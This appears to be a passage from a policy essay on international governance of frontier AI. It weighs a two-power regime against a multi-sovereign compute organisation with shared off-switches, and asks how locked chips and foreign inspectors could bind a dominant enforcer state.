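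The two powers might not use such an opportunity, because they are rivals and each would like other countries on its side. But they would share an interest in preventing a third frontier competitor, as Washington and Moscow did in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In August 1967 the American and Soviet governments presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including the original 25-year term and a promise to negotiate on disarmament, because the two governments wanted their signatures. Countries that make essential chip equipment might have similar influence over a joint AI regime, but most countries would have little.

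A joint regime could also turn into rule by one power. If China fell far behind or had a political crisis, the United States would keep the inspection system without an equal partner to watch how it was used. The two-processor hardware would have the same weakness if one bloc could no longer make its part.

A multi-sovereign arrangement, proposed in 2026, would give many more states the means to intervene. An international organisation would hold most frontier compute at a few secure sites and develop AI there. It could stop dangerous work by cutting off access to its chips and models. Each participating state could also monitor AI projects and halt them, first through shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, by acting alone. No single state would run the organisation, and its members could shut it down if its officials abused their power.

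Unlike an agreement between two powers, sharing the power to shut down AI projects among many countries would give states such as France and Britain some protection against collusion. They could form an open coalition early and announce which AI projects would make them intervene, to push the larger powers to join. But this shared power is useful only if a country can still use it when a superpower objects. Many countries could not safely sabotage an American or Chinese data centre, and those that could might mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Letting more states act alone makes abuse by one enforcer less likely but a mistaken attack more likely. Concentrating compute in a joint organisation would also give it an enormous advantage if it escaped its members' control.

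### Whether a bound enforcer is still dominant

Roland (2003), reviewing Ikenberry's *After Victory*, describes three ways of keeping order after a war. States can balance each other's power, rely on one state's superiority, or set up a constitutional framework that limits what the strong can do. Roland quotes Ikenberry's view that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". An enforcer can fit both the second and third categories if it is much stronger than other states but accepts rules about how it uses that strength. Which category describes it better then depends on whether it could abandon those rules.

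One way to measure how well rules bind a dominant enforcer is the time it would need, after rejecting them, to gain a lead that nobody could overcome. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran agreement similarly wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb if it broke the agreement, so that other countries had time to respond. If an AI enforcer obeyed a cap on training but kept all its chips free to use, other states might have very little time. It would still have to develop and deploy whatever gave it that lead, but it could start at once. If its chips were locked and other countries could stop supplying new ones, it might need years to build its own chip factories.

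An enforcer bound only by votes, expiry dates and promises would still be dominant, because it could ignore them whenever the gain was large enough. It could lose that freedom if states able to resist pressure controlled physical limits on its compute. It might remain the richest country and do most of the inspecting, but it could no longer impose limits on other states while escaping them itself.

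The self-defeat argument no longer applies to an enforcer with locked chips and foreign inspectors. Such an enforcer cannot easily keep the frontier AI it forbids, so its lead need not grow, and other states can check it. The argument still applies to an enforcer whose limits depend on its own continued consent, and to the period before the locks are in place, when the strongest state has to help build a system that will restrain it. Even afterwards, that state's government could misuse its register of computers and its licensing powers at home.
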